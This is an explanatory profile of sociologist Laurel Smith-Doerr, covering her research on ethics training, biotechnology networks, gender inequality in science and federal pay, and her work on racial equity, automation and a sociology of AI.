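# Laurel Smith-Doerr: career and research on science, organizations and artificial intelligence

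## Career: from Arizona to Boston University and UMass Amherst

Laurel Smith-Doerr is a sociologist who studies how scientists and engineers organize their work and how that organization affects who gets ahead. She is a professor of sociology at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and associate chair of the department, according to UMass Amherst's *Laurel Smith-Doerr*. She began by studying biotechnology firms in the 1990s and later studied ethics training, the pay and patents of women scientists, artificial intelligence, and the work of long-haul truck drivers. In a self-description for UMass Amherst, she lists "the science of science", or research on how research gets done, as a broad interest. That interest led her to study social networks, from alliances among companies to small interdisciplinary teams.

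Most of this work falls between two fields, science and technology studies (STS) and organizational sociology. STS scholars study science and technology as social activities shaped by people, institutions and power. They might ask why a laboratory took up one problem and dropped another, or who made that decision. Organizational sociologists study how the structure and routines of firms, agencies and universities shape what people in them do and get. If women keep leaving a laboratory, an organizational sociologist looks at how it assigns projects and promotions. The field's distinction between hierarchy and network forms is important in Smith-Doerr's writing. In a hierarchy, people work under ranked levels of authority, so a bench scientist answers to a group leader, who answers to a director. In a network form, teams or firms collaborate through horizontal ties and have no common superior.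 A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, rules and organizations that make it work. For a hospital's diagnostic software, the system includes the nurses who enter the data and the managers who decide when a doctor may overrule the software.

### Arizona, Boston and Florence

According to UMass Amherst, Smith-Doerr earned a BA in sociology from Pomona College in 1991, then an MA (1993) and a PhD (1999) in sociology from the University of Arizona. In 1996, she published an article on biotechnology networks with Walter Powell and Kenneth Koput.

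From Arizona she went to Boston University. She was still on the sociology faculty there in October 2010, when the department published *Prof. Smith-Doerr Elected to Advisory Board* (2010), congratulating "Professor Laurel Smith-Doerr" on a new appointment. "Professor" is a form of address here, so she may have been either an associate or a full professor. During these years she published a book and an article on women in the life sciences and spent two periods away from Boston.

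In 2004–05 Smith-Doerr held a Jean Monnet Fellowship at the Robert Schuman Centre for Advanced Studies, part of the European University Institute in Florence, and belonged to its forum on universities and innovation systems (bepress, *About Laurel Smith-Doerr*). By then she was already studying how graduate programs teach ethics to scientists, a subject that led to her next post. In *Learning to reflect or deflect*, a book chapter on American policy, Smith-Doerr (2006) examined the ethics training that US life scientists receive.

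### Ethics rules and what scientists do with them

Smith-Doerr worked as a program director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency that supports research and education across the sciences. Successive calls for grant proposals indicate roughly when she held the post. The NSF listed Priscilla Regan as program director in the 2006 edition of *Ethics Education in Science and Engineering (EESE)*. In the version current in late 2008, it listed Smith-Doerr first among the program's contacts. After May 2009, it listed Kelly Joyce instead, at the same office and telephone number. Joyce and Smith-Doerr were later first and second authors of the 2021 article that called for a sociology of AI.

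The program paid for research and teaching projects to improve ethics education, mainly for graduate students. It had about $2.4 million for six to twelve grants, most capped at $300,000 and none longer than three years. When Smith-Doerr took this job, she already had several years of evidence that ethics requirements were not working well.

Smith-Doerr presented that evidence mainly in *Decoupling Policy and Practice* (2008), an article in the journal *Minerva*. Many graduate programs in science had begun to require ethics courses, but little was known about how scientists received or used them. Smith-Doerr used websites and interviews to examine the requirements in the biosciences in the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy between 2000 and 2005. She found that scientists who took ethical issues seriously were seen as exceptional, and concluded that the policies of the time might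 be ineffective.

Decoupling, the word in the title, is a gap between an organization's formal policy and what its members do day to day. It differs from disobedience because everyone complies with the formal requirements. For example, a funder requires ethics training, a university adds a course or an online module, and the student completes it. If nothing in the laboratory changes, the policy is decoupled from practice, and nobody has much reason to notice because the paperwork is in order.

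Thirty life scientists in the same three countries were interviewed from 2000 to 2003. Scientists in all three disliked how ethics policies reached them, but for different reasons. In Britain, where the rules came attached to Research Council money, they were skeptical and expected the rules to change whenever the council's leadership did. Italian scientists often complained that there was no national funding or policy, while the European requirements were so complex that successful applicants hired outside consultants to complete the ethics section of a grant application. The Americans objected to the web-based modules introduced by the National Institutes of Health policy.

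The Italian consultants are a nearly pure case of decoupling, since the application has its ethics section but the people who will do the research did not write it. The interviews also suggested that shallow routines kept apart from daily research might do more harm than no training at all, if they put young researchers off the subject. This is conjecture, because thirty people's opinions of a training module do not measure how they behave afterwards. Smith-Doerr herself concluded in *Minerva* that the policies "may be" ineffective.

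In a later survey, *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*, 132 respondents (54.1 percent) reported that their integrity training had had no effect, while 109 (44.7 percent) felt more prepared to deal with ethical issues. Online tutorials were the most common form of training, at 62.7 percent. These results, which are also self-reported, fit Smith-Doerr's doubts about the typical training requirement, but they are hard to reconcile with a stronger version of those doubts, that mandatory training never helps anyone.

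Some of the NSF program's terms closely match the complaints in the interviews. The agency warned applicants that it was unlikely to fund web-based modules unless they significantly advanced the practice of ethics education. It wanted ideas that went well beyond discussing a few scenarios and then asking students to rate the session. It also declined to pay for starting, or slightly improving, the training that federal research-integrity mandates already required. Education projects had to run at more than one institution and evaluate their results. The match is good evidence that others at the agency shared Smith-Doerr's diagnosis, but weak evidence that she wrote the terms, because seven NSF directorates ran the program together, the call had ten contact officers, and the same terms stayed in place under Joyce.

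In 2009 Smith-Doerr received the NSF Director's Award for Collaborative Integration. According to bepress, the award recognized her leadership of the ethics program and her work with the agency's policy office on the America COMPETES Act, a 2007 law that requires institutions to provide training in the responsible and ethical conduct of research. Helping the NSF carry out this requirement was largely consistent with her published doubts about whether such requirements changed much, because she objected to how agencies and universities put ethics policies into effect, and a program officer has some say in that.

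After the NSF post, Smith-Doerr returned to the problem with a different method. For *Mind the Gap* (2015), she and Itai Vardi, of Boston University, observed chemists in three laboratory groups in academic and industrial settings to see how they dealt with ethics-related policies. They let the chemists define which policies those were. The study drew on Daniel Kleinman and Steven Vallas's idea of "asymmetrical convergence", which holds that universities and companies increasingly overlap, but that universities have moved further toward commercial norms than companies have toward academic ones. Smith-Doerr and Vardi argued that hardly anyone had looked at how this affects daily laboratory life.

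They found variation in how the groups handled ethics policies. This refines the argument of the earlier *Minerva* article, in which decoupling appears to be what generally happens to ethics rules in the life sciences, with details that differ by country. If groups of chemists differ, then the size of the gap between policy and practice depends at least partly on the particular workplace, which managers and scientists can change. Three groups are enough to show that variation exists, but too few to tell whether companies or universities usually do better.

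In October 2010, Boston University announced Smith-Doerr's appointment to the advisory board of a new national center for ethics in science and engineering at the University of Illinois. The NSF was funding the center with $5 million.

### The Institute for Social Science Research

Smith-Doerr moved to UMass Amherst to direct its Institute for Social Science Research (ISSR), which helps social scientists across the university do and fund their research. The institute describes itself as an interdisciplinary hub that offers research design, methods training, consultation and grant support. It holds regular sessions on funding, and its staff work with applicants as they develop proposals. The college of social and behavioral sciences, the provost's office and the vice-chancellor for research sponsor the institute.

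Smith-Doerr became director of UMass Amherst's Institute for Social Science Research in 2012 or 2013, but the university's own accounts differ on the date. UMass Amherst's *Joya Misra Appointed Director of the Institute for Social Science Research* (2019) lists her as director "since 2012," while UMass Amherst's *Jennifer Lundquist* lists Lundquist, also a sociologist at the university, as founding interim director from 2011 to 2013. *Laurel Smith-Doerr*, a profile from the Social Science Research Council, describes Smith-Doerr as "inaugural director." Lundquist could have set the institute up on an interim basis, with Smith-Doerr as its first regular director. Both dates could be right if the two terms overlapped, or if one account counts from the appointment and the other from the handover. Smith-Doerr's directorship ended on September 1, 2019, when the sociologist Joya Misra succeeded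 her.

It is harder to say what changed at ISSR in between. Misra, her successor, spoke of the institute's impact on the college and the university under Smith-Doerr but gave no particulars. The institute had an interim head before Smith-Doerr, who provided settled leadership for six or seven years. By the middle of that period it also had an associate director from outside sociology. Henry Renski, a professor of regional planning, held the post for three years, and the political scientist Kevin Young took over for 2018–19, as announced in UMass Amherst's *Young Named Associate Director of Institute for Social Science Research*. Renski and Smith-Doerr also co-authored, with others, a study of faculty unions and equal pay and the report on the 2018 workshops about technology, racial equity and the future of work.

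### Faculty equity and editorial posts

While running ISSR, Smith-Doerr co-edited the fourth edition of the *Handbook of Science and Technology Studies* (MIT Press, 2017) with Ulrike Felt, Rayvon Fouché and Clark Miller. Editors of such a handbook choose which topics to present as central to the field and who writes about them, so the role is a fair sign of her standing in STS.

Smith-Doerr's largest project in the following years was UMass ADVANCE, a program for equity among science and engineering faculty. She was principal investigator on the $3.1 million NSF award that funded it, according to UMass Amherst's *Laurel Smith-Doerr Gave NSF Distinguished Lecture on Advancing Equity*. The NSF makes these awards to change how universities work so that women on the faculty, including women of color, can advance. The Amherst team focused on collaboration because it believed that resources, recognition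 and working relationships determine who can take part in research on equal terms. Between 2018 and the publication of UMass Amherst's *UMass ADVANCE's Laurel Smith-Doerr Discusses Federal Support for Mass. Research and Innovation*, the program worked with more than 100 faculty fellows from 54 departments and gave nearly two dozen research teams a total of $210,000 in seed and mentoring grants.

The program also studied its own campus. *Smith-Doerr, Laurel*, a UMass Amherst repository list, includes a paper based on 57 interviews with faculty in 14 science and engineering departments. Misra, Ethel Mickey, Ember Skye Kanelee and Smith-Doerr compared faculty of the same rank and department who differed by race and gender. Earlier research had mostly relied on university-wide surveys, which can show that women feel less included on average but give little information about where. Women of color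 found their departments least inclusive, followed by white women, white men, and men of color, most of whom were foreign-born.

The department also mattered a great deal. The four researchers sorted departments into inclusive, improving and marginalizing ones, and attributed the differences to how faculty perceived representation, collegiality and democratic leadership. Colleagues in inclusive and marginalizing departments largely agreed about which kind of department they worked in, whatever their race or gender, while those in improving departments disagreed more. One plausible reason is that reform improves treatment for some members before others, though interviews from a single period cannot test that.

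The team used such findings to make practical tools. A survey showed that women were less clear than men about personnel processes, and that women from underrepresented racial minorities were the least clear about tenure and promotion, so the team wrote a checklist for department heads to examine how their department makes decisions. The team also wrote a three-part guide to research collaborations, from the first agreement to the division of credit.

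Smith-Doerr has described the ADVANCE grant as a chance to put social science into practice on campus, after years of NSF grants for basic research. In a 2021 essay, *Universities Should Look in the Mirror*, she complained that colleges employ experts on equity but rarely apply what those experts know to the colleges themselves. The complaint resembles the one about ethics training. In both cases, an institution has the right words or research but doesn't change its routines. Counts of fellowships and seed grants measure ADVANCE's activity, and the department interviews compare one department with another. Neither shows whether the program has closed the gap at Amherst, because neither tracks how pay, promotion or retention changed after it began.

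In April 2023 the university announced that Smith-Doerr and two colleagues in her department, David Cort and Donald Tomaskovic-Devey, would edit the *American Sociological Review*, the leading journal of the American Sociological Association. Their term began in January 2024 and was to last at least three years, according to UMass Amherst's *American Sociological Review Names New Editors* (2023). For 2026–27 Smith-Doerr has a fellowship at the Russell Sage Foundation to study truck drivers and automation.

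## Biotechnology networks and gender inequality in science

Smith-Doerr's research on gender inequality grew out of a study of companies. In *Interorganizational collaboration and the locus of innovation*, Powell, Koput and Smith-Doerr (1996) argued that when an industry's knowledge is complex, still growing and scattered across many organizations, innovation happens in networks of organizations that learn from each other, more than in any single firm.

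Biotechnology suited the question because no organization had all the necessary skills in-house, so organizations formed alliances. The field's founding discoveries came out of university laboratories in the early 1970s. The start-ups that tried to turn them into medicines lacked much of what they needed to fund research, run clinical trials, win regulatory approval, and manufacture and sell a product. Established pharmaceutical companies could do most of this but knew little of the new biology.

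### How alliances lead to more alliances

The three researchers tested their argument on dedicated biotechnology firms from 1990 to 1994. *Network Position and Firm Performance*, a later paper by Powell, Koput, Smith-Doerr and others on 388 firms between 1988 and 1997, explains how the group measured ties. They studied independent companies working on human medicines and diagnostics, and included universities, hospitals and large drug companies only as partners. They took each firm's formal agreements from BioScan, an industry directory, and sorted them by purpose, such as research, financing, clinical trials or marketing. They used these records to measure how long a firm had been collaborating, how varied its partnerships were and how central it was in the network.

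Centrality was difficult to measure because biotechnology firms rarely dealt directly with each other. Early in the project, only 2 percent of their ties were with other biotechnology firms. The researchers therefore also counted two firms as connected when they shared a partner, such as a university. In 1996 they scored each firm by its number of connections. In the later paper they used a score that also rises when the firms it is connected to are themselves well connected.

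The 1996 tests compared each firm with itself in other years. This removes the effect of lasting advantages, such as a famous founder, because the firm has them in every year.

The results supported a cycle that begins when a firm enters a research and development (R&D) alliance, which Powell and colleagues called the "admission ticket". Its staff learn to manage partnerships by running the alliance, and the firm uses that skill to take on other kinds of partners. Its experience and variety of partners move it toward the center of the network, where it has better access to information and resources. It then grows and enters new R&D alliances, which start the cycle again.

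In this account, growth results from collaboration. The later paper supports that reading, since a firm's size did not predict its alliances or its performance, while central firms went on to obtain more patents, sell more and hire more people. Additional experience with alliances brought diminishing gains. Powell, White and colleagues (2005) noted in *Network Dynamics and Field Evolution* that older firms with few links were the most likely to fail in the 1996 study.

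These findings explain why the authors saw innovation as taking place in the network. If a firm's discoveries depend on what it learns from its partners, a researcher who looks only inside the firm will miss much of the process. The findings explain less about how the cycle starts. Age, size and in-house research spending did not predict R&D alliances, and Powell and colleagues suggested that friendships from graduate school and the need for money and credibility played a part. Comparing a firm with itself also cannot rule out advantages that change over time. A sudden improvement in a firm's science may both attract partners and help it grow, and a firm may lose partners because it is in trouble.

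*Administrative Science Quarterly*, the journal that published the article, gave it an Award for Scholarly Contribution in 2002, according to UMass Amherst.

### From firms to the scientists in them

In *Women's Work* (2004), Smith-Doerr argued that women advanced further in biotechnology firms than in universities or established pharmaceutical companies. There was reason to expect the opposite, because elite male scientists had founded most of the biotechnology firms, and with few written rules an old boys' network could decide who got ahead. Universities and large companies have formal procedures for promotion.

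Smith-Doerr built the dataset from applications that universities had sent to the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, a US funding agency. It covered more than 2,000 people with PhDs in fields such as molecular biology and genetics, according to Denise Bielby's 2006 review of *Women's Work*. They were on average five years out of graduate school, as McGowan reported in *Third-tier Grads Do Better Than Mid-ranked Grads*. Smith-Doerr also interviewed 47 people and did fieldwork in 12 biotechnology firms.

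The study classified biotechnology firms working on human medicines as networks, and universities and multinational drug companies as hierarchies. The main outcome was whether a scientist had moved into a supervisory position.

Smith-Doerr drew the explanation from the interviews. Scientists in biotechnology firms had the flexibility to choose whom to work with and depended less on one boss. The work was also transparent. People worked with many colleagues inside and outside the firm, so more of them could see who was good at the job, and managers had more trouble hiding bias. Firms also rewarded teams. One woman said her colleagues at a biotechnology firm kept her project moving while she was on maternity leave, whereas researchers at the academic institute where she had been a postdoc were territorial about their work.

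Bielby found the results intriguing but the explanation incomplete. She wanted to know more about how a flexible structure leads to fair treatment on the job, and about the policies and procedures that made these firms accessible to women. This is a strong criticism, because a manager who is free to assemble a team can use that freedom to include women or to exclude them.

The book offers another possible reason for women's success. Many sociologists explain women's worse jobs by a queue, in which employers rank men first and turn to women when they run short of men. Smith-Doerr argued that the queue matters less in a field where knowledge is expanding and women have the same educational advantages as men. Women had gained access to elite doctoral programs, and through them to the male scientists at the center of the industry. If so, a flat firm might not be any fairer if its field is stagnant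 or the women it recruits lack such connections.

In the 1996 study, the researchers measured how connected each biotechnology firm was, but in the 2004 comparison Smith-Doerr treated biotechnology firms in general as network organizations. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of networks from that of being small, young or financed by venture capital. A closer test would compare how well women did in well-connected and isolated biotechnology firms.

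### What "eight times more likely" means

The publisher advertises the book with the claim that women scientists in small for-profit companies are "eight times more likely" than women in universities to head a research lab. Smith-Doerr reported the underlying figure as 7.9 in her lecture slides, *How Organizational Structure can Foster Equity* (2021), based on a statistical model of 2,062 scientists. That figure is for moving into a supervisory position, a broader category than heading a lab, and the hierarchical organizations in the comparison include drug companies as well as universities.

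The slides also present the 7.9 as a change in odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In a hypothetical setting where 10 percent of women lead labs, their odds of leading one are 10 to 90. Odds eight times higher are 80 to 90, so 80 of every 170 women, or about 47 percent, would lead labs. Someone who reads "eight times more likely" in the ordinary sense would expect 80 percent.

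The gap between eightfold odds and eight times the share depends on the starting share. If, hypothetically, 2 percent of women lead labs, eightfold odds raise the share to about 14 percent, close to the 16 percent implied by the ordinary reading of eight times the share. If 30 percent lead labs, eightfold odds raise the share to about 77 percent, while eight times the share would be an impossible 240 percent. The eightfold figure therefore shows a large difference between the settings but not how many women supervised in either one.

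The slides also give a 60 percent decrease in women's odds of supervising in hierarchies. This figure and the 7.9-fold increase must have different baselines (one may compare women with men, for instance), because reversing a 7.9-fold increase would give a decrease of about 87 percent. Combining the two figures would therefore be a mistake.

The most useful result in the slides is that the type of workplace made no difference for men. If small firms simply had more supervisory posts for each scientist, men should have benefited too. So either these workplaces affected women differently, or the women who worked in them differed from women elsewhere.

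Women's advantage in biotechnology firms could well reflect which women choose to work there, since the model controls only for years since the PhD and the prestige of the doctoral program. One interviewee described a friend who had given up a tenured post at an elite university for a biotechnology firm because the chairman ran the department as an autocracy. A woman who makes that move is probably accomplished and determined, and might have ended up in charge almost anywhere. If women had more reason than men to leave universities like this, their choices could produce an advantage that appears only among women. The bias could also run in the opposite direction if the women with the best academic prospects stayed in universities.

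In the data, women in biotechnology firms were more likely to supervise than women of similar career age and training elsewhere, but this does not show that a particular woman would have improved her chances by moving to one. To test that, a researcher would need to follow the same women as they changed employers, or find an event that pushed scientists into one kind of workplace regardless of their ambitions.

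### Patents and company founders

Smith-Doerr then looked for the same pattern in patents. In *Women Inventors in Context* (2008), Whittington and Smith-Doerr used US patent records to study 961 life scientists in American universities and companies, accounting for education and career history. In universities, women were less likely than men to patent. Women in biotechnology firms were more likely to begin patenting than women in more hierarchical organizations, but they did not obtain more patents.

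That summary of the result comes from Roth and Sonnert (2011), in *The costs and benefits of 'red tape'*, who consider the number of patents arguably a better sign of career success. One patent in a whole career is indeed a modest achievement, but the step from none to one may be where colleagues most often leave women out. The 2008 result fits the idea that flexible teams help women join commercial projects, but it does not indicate that such teams help them keep up with the most productive inventors. Self-selection is again a problem, because scientists who want to invent things have good reason to join a biotechnology firm.

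Women were much less well represented among company founders. With Dan Monti and Jim McQuaid, Smith-Doerr found that 20.7 percent of Massachusetts biotechnology firms had at least one woman founder in 2006, although women made up 41.6 percent of US life scientists in 2002. Immigrants showed the reverse pattern, since 42.2 percent of the firms had an immigrant founder, while 21 percent of life scientists were foreign-born. The comparison for women understates the gender gap, because if every firm had two founders drawn at random from US life scientists, about 66 percent of firms would have at least one woman founder. So even if biotechnology firms promoted women more fairly, most of the founders, who choose the first staff and own the first shares, were still men.

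According to *Gender disparity in U.S. patenting* (2025), an analysis of 3.7 million US patents, women's participation in patenting has grown, but they remain significantly underrepresented. Patents with at least one woman inventor also receive fewer citations than those of all-male teams. Because the analysis covers patents of every kind, it does not show whether biotechnology firms still do better than other employers.

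### When a lack of rules hurts women

Roth and Sonnert also studied a workplace where informality seemed to harm women. The workplace, which they did not name, was a research organization attached to an American university, with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2004 it had 84 female and 313 male scientists. They combined personnel and publication records with 60 interviews and a survey of 308 employees.

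The scientists there disliked bureaucracy and had kept it to a minimum. Promotion criteria were vague, and many women believed the organization operated by unwritten rules. Some scientists did not know they could ask for retention bonuses or cash awards, because this information spread by word of mouth. One woman was told there was no room in her building for her postdoctoral fellow, then saw male colleagues get space there for theirs. When she asked about the policy, she learned that there was none. Women who weren't scientists reported similar trouble with promotions.

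The study covers a single organization with no comparison group, and only about a third of employees answered the survey. It still weakens any simple claim that fewer rules are better for women. It does less damage to Smith-Doerr's own version of the argument, because the organization was informal but hierarchical. Each project leader had great authority over a team and little oversight from above. A junior scientist who fell out with her project leader had few other people to turn to, whereas Smith-Doerr's interviewees in biotechnology firms could find other collaborators.

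Roth and Sonnert cite a 2007 study of start-ups that is harder to reconcile with that argument. James Baron and colleagues found the highest share of women in core scientific roles at firms whose leaders used bureaucratic methods to reward merit. By contrast, Smith-Doerr cites Alexandra Kalev's 2009 finding that women and people of color fared better in large companies that used collaborative teams drawn from several departments. The two results are compatible if women benefit both from a choice of colleagues and from clear rules about pay and promotion.

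Smith-Doerr has moved toward such a position. In slides for a National Academies workshop, *Understanding Career Contexts for PhDs in the Life Sciences* (2009), she asked when rules help women and when bureaucratic procedures hide bias. By 2021 she was recommending that employers give women and workers of color more autonomy, reward teams as well as individuals, and be open about how they distribute resources and credit. A large bureaucracy could follow much of this advice without flattening its hierarchy. The women in Roth and Sonnert's study worked without such openness about resources.

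### Pay in federal science agencies

Federal agencies are a good place to test how pay rules affect gender inequality, because most of their employees are paid on a standard scale, the General Schedule. *Gender Pay Gaps in U.S. Federal Science Agencies* (Smith-Doerr, Tomaskovic-Devey and colleagues, 2019) uses personnel records for 1994–2008, obtained through a freedom of information request. The wider project had over 16 million records, and the article covers seven agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, the NSF, the Department of Energy and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

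The researchers divided each agency's pay gap into three parts. One part reflects differences between individual men and women, such as education and experience. Another arises because men and women work in different occupations and grades. The rest is the difference in pay between men and women with the same job, location, grade and experience.

UMass Amherst reported in *Researchers Find Explanations for Gender Pay Gaps Across Federal Government Science Agencies* that the factors behind the gap varied widely by agency. Individual characteristics accounted for about 84 percent of the gap at the NSF but about 47 percent at NOAA. Occupation and grade accounted for about 33 percent at the Department of Agriculture and less than 9 percent at the NSF. In agencies built around engineering and the physical sciences, men more often earned more than women in the same job. In agencies for the life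 sciences or interdisciplinary research, more of the gap came from differences in individual characteristics.

These percentages are shares of each agency's gap and don't show how large the gap was. The part due to individual characteristics may also be unfair, since an agency may hire men and women with different backgrounds into different jobs in a way that preserves men's advantage. The difference within jobs is more suggestive of discrimination but doesn't prove it, because personnel records can miss things such as the quality of someone's work. The study provides good evidence that agencies under one government, with largely the same pay system, produced unequal pay in different ways.

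The American Sociological Association's section on inequality, poverty and mobility awarded the article its Devah Pager Prize in 2020. The pay gap had narrowed over the years the article covers, according to Women in Academia Report's *New Report Documents the Persistence of a Gender Pay Gap* (2019). A larger analysis, *Equal Job, Unequal Pay*, covers 334 government agencies from 1973 to 2023. Women earned 19.8 percent less than men overall, but 0.8 percent less than men with the same local office, occupation, rank and tenure. The second figure is small partly because it compares people of equal rank, so it excludes pay differences that result from women's lower promotion rates.

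The federal results limit how far the argument from biotechnology can be generalized. *Women's Work* compares workplaces within the life sciences, so the culture of the field cannot easily explain its results. But the larger differences within jobs at engineering and physical science agencies suggest that a structure that helps women in biology may do less for them in engineering. Smith-Doerr and colleagues also found that managers in some interdisciplinary agencies used their discretion to pay men outside the standard scale more often than women, which raised men's earnings.

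## The call for a sociology of artificial intelligence

Smith-Doerr came to artificial intelligence (AI) through a question about jobs. In spring 2018, while directing ISSR, she led three NSF-funded workshops on emerging technologies, racial equity and the future of work. She organized them with the university's chief diversity officer Enobong Branch, computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein, engineer Shannon Roberts and regional planner Henry Renski.

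UMass Amherst's *Campus Team Completes Workshops on Racial Equity, Future of Work* reports that in March, scholars on campus helped prepare questions for the series. In April, about 40 social scientists, computer scientists, engineers and other professionals from around the country met for two days. In June, the team took the ideas from April to Boston and asked community groups, nonprofits, worker organizations and policy agencies whether the ideas matched their experience.

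Each organizer led one of the April sessions. Zilberstein's was on AI and the future of work, Roberts's on driving and automation, and Branch's on how race, gender and skill combine. Renski's was on "spatial mismatch", the distance between where low-income workers live and where the jobs are. Smith-Doerr led the session on knowledge production, which concerned who designs new technologies and in what kind of organization. Roberts (2019), in *Racial Equity, Automation, and the Future of Work*, explained that the team wanted a mixed group because social scientists working alone would understand little of the computing, and computer scientists working alone might make racial inequality worse.

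Smith-Doerr returned to her own theme at a policy conference that November. In *The Organization of Knowledge Production*, she treated the lack of racial diversity among technology's designers as partly a problem of how firms and universities organize work (Smith-Doerr, 2018). High-tech firms pay many of their workers well, but not all of them, and both firms and universities tend to sort people into different jobs by race and gender. She asked whether more equal design work could lead to more equitable technology.

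That question goes beyond her research on biotechnology, which linked flatter organizations to women's careers but did not examine whether those firms developed different medicines. A diverse team may be quicker to notice that a face-recognition program fails on darker skin, but its members may have no say in what the company sells or who buys it. Researchers would have to compare products as well as careers to show that a team's diversity affects what it makes. Smith-Doerr posed this link as a question in the paper's abstract.

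### Who wins and who loses

Renski, Smith-Doerr and colleagues published their conclusions in 2020 as *Racial Equity and the Future of Work*, in a journal for architects and designers. They set aside predictions about the end of work, because automation creates jobs as well as destroying them, and wrote that the relevant question was "who wins and who loses". Their main historical example was the automation of American farming and manufacturing in the 20th century, when Black households bore much of the harm and saw little of the gain.

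The team ranked 695 occupations by their risk of automation, combining two sets of estimates from 2017, one by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne and one by the McKinsey Global Institute. Both sets are based on the skills an occupation requires. In both, routine tasks count as easy to automate, and tasks that need judgment, creativity or social intelligence count as hard. Management, computing, engineering, science and law therefore looked fairly secure, and architects, planners and civil engineers fell in the least vulnerable tenth. The team also cited earlier research showing that people of color were overrepresented in high-risk work such as transportation, production, administrative support and food preparation.

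The cities with the most vulnerable jobs tended to be smaller, older and less racially diverse. This is consistent with the pattern by occupation, but a program aimed at those cities could miss many of the workers of color whose jobs are at risk.

More recent evidence contradicts the ranking for computing and much other professional work. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (2026) measures how far people already use AI for the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to uses that automate a task. Computer programmers came first at 75 percent, CBS News reported, followed by customer service representatives at 70 percent. Financial analysts (57 percent) and information security analysts (49 percent) were also in the top ten. Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more on average than workers in the unexposed group, according to TechInformed. The white share of that quarter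 was 11 percentage points higher than in the unexposed group, and the Asian share was nearly double. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) found similar patterns by race, pay and education, but it builds partly on Anthropic's earlier work, so the two results are not fully independent.

Renski and colleagues had already noted that AI was taking over a growing range of non-routine tasks, but their ranking relied on estimates from 2017 and could not reflect the change. The newer measures mostly cover software that handles text, data and code, rather than robots or driverless trucks, so a warehouse worker's low score does not prove that the job is safe.

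Exposure to AI is also different from losing a job to it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But in exposed occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks. The economists do not present this as proof that AI was the cause. The pattern weakens when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

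Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in a national household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 showed no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young workers who had no degree, even when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but were not actively searching. Both results can be right, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer may take a job in another field, which lowers employment in programming without adding to unemployment.

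Who loses also depends on who can recover from a lost job. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026) counts 37.1 million highly exposed workers, about 70 percent of them in jobs whose holders are, on average, well able to move to other work. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are poorly placed to do so because of small savings, age, narrow skills or few local openings, and 86 percent of them are women. The National Partnership for Women & Families (2026), an advocacy group, reports that women of color hold more than 30 percent of the most "AI-vulnerable" jobs. A well-paid programmer can therefore be more exposed than an office clerk and still have less to fear. These findings suggest that the question Renski and colleagues asked was better than the ranking they used to answer it, though they were right to put administrative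 support among the jobs at risk.

The workshop participants also wanted researchers to study the companies that build AI. They considered this more urgent than research on schools and universities, because the companies are already shaping technology and today's students will not do so for many years. Access was the main obstacle, since private firms hold even basic data on who designs AI. Renski and colleagues hoped that firms might be open to research partnerships because they had publicly supported diversity and equitable AI.

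Smith-Doerr's work on ethics rules is a reason for doubt, because she found that organizations can adopt a policy without changing their routines. A partnership may also influence the researcher more than the firm. *How should social science think about AI?* (Farrell, 2026) describes a *New York Times* essay, which Farrell wrote with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, about how AI laboratories increasingly shape academic research. A sociologist who needs a company's permission to observe its engineers has an incentive not to offend it.

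### ZIP codes and the 2021 article

In 2021, Smith-Doerr joined a broader appeal to her own discipline, "Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence", published in the sociology journal *Socius*. Kelly Joyce, who had followed her at the NSF ethics program, was the lead author, with Smith-Doerr second and six others. This description is based on two university accounts: Storz's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Requires the Guidance of Sociology*, written for Drexel University, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Benjamin Shestakofsky’s co-authored article on the sociology of AI published in Socius*. Storz quotes only Joyce and another author, Susan Bell, and Smith-Doerr may not put the argument the same way.

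The eight authors proposed that sociologists study AI as a sociotechnical system. They focused mainly on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in existing data and uses them to sort people or predict what they will do. They argued above all that data about people are almost always data about inequality too.

Joyce gives the example of the ZIP code. Because American neighborhoods are segregated, a ZIP code often carries information about race and class, but an engineer may see it as a neutral fact since everyone has an address.

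Suppose a bank trains a program on its past loans and leaves race out of the data. The bank serves two areas with 1,000 residents each, of whom 800 are Black in the first area and 100 in the second. If the program learns from old defaults to reject everyone in the first area, it rejects 800 of the 900 Black residents, or 89 percent, and 200 of the 1,100 others, or 18 percent. Even without data on race, the program produces nearly the same result as a rule based on race.

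The harm can then reinforce itself. Joyce said that AI systems treat correlations as causes and use them to decide what happens next. Strictly speaking, the program needs only the correlation, and the mistake comes when the bank acts as though living in the first area made a person a bad risk. Without loans, residents there cannot repair houses or open shops, so the area gets poorer and looks even riskier in the next round of data.

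Medical records pose a similar problem. If a patient cannot afford the bus fare to follow-up appointments and gets worse, the record may suggest that the treatment failed. A program that learns from many such records could steer poor patients away from a treatment that works. Joyce argued that outcomes in these records often reflect class and racism more than how well the treatment works. The authors also cited an algorithm that recommended less care for Black patients than for white patients with the same conditions.

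The weak part of the argument is that it underestimates AI practitioners. Joyce says they may not know that data about one thing are also data about another, but many knew this by 2021. *Racial Equity and the Future of Work*, which Smith-Doerr co-wrote, had already cited a 2017 paper in *Science* by three computer scientists, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, on how AI picks up human stereotypes from text.

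An organization that knows about the problem still has to decide what to do about it. The bank could delete the ZIP codes, but other details, such as the school an applicant attended, may reveal much of the same information. And a health department might want to keep ZIP codes so it can send more doctors to neglected areas. The same data can help or harm the same people depending on how an organization uses it, which is a good reason to study the organization along with the program.

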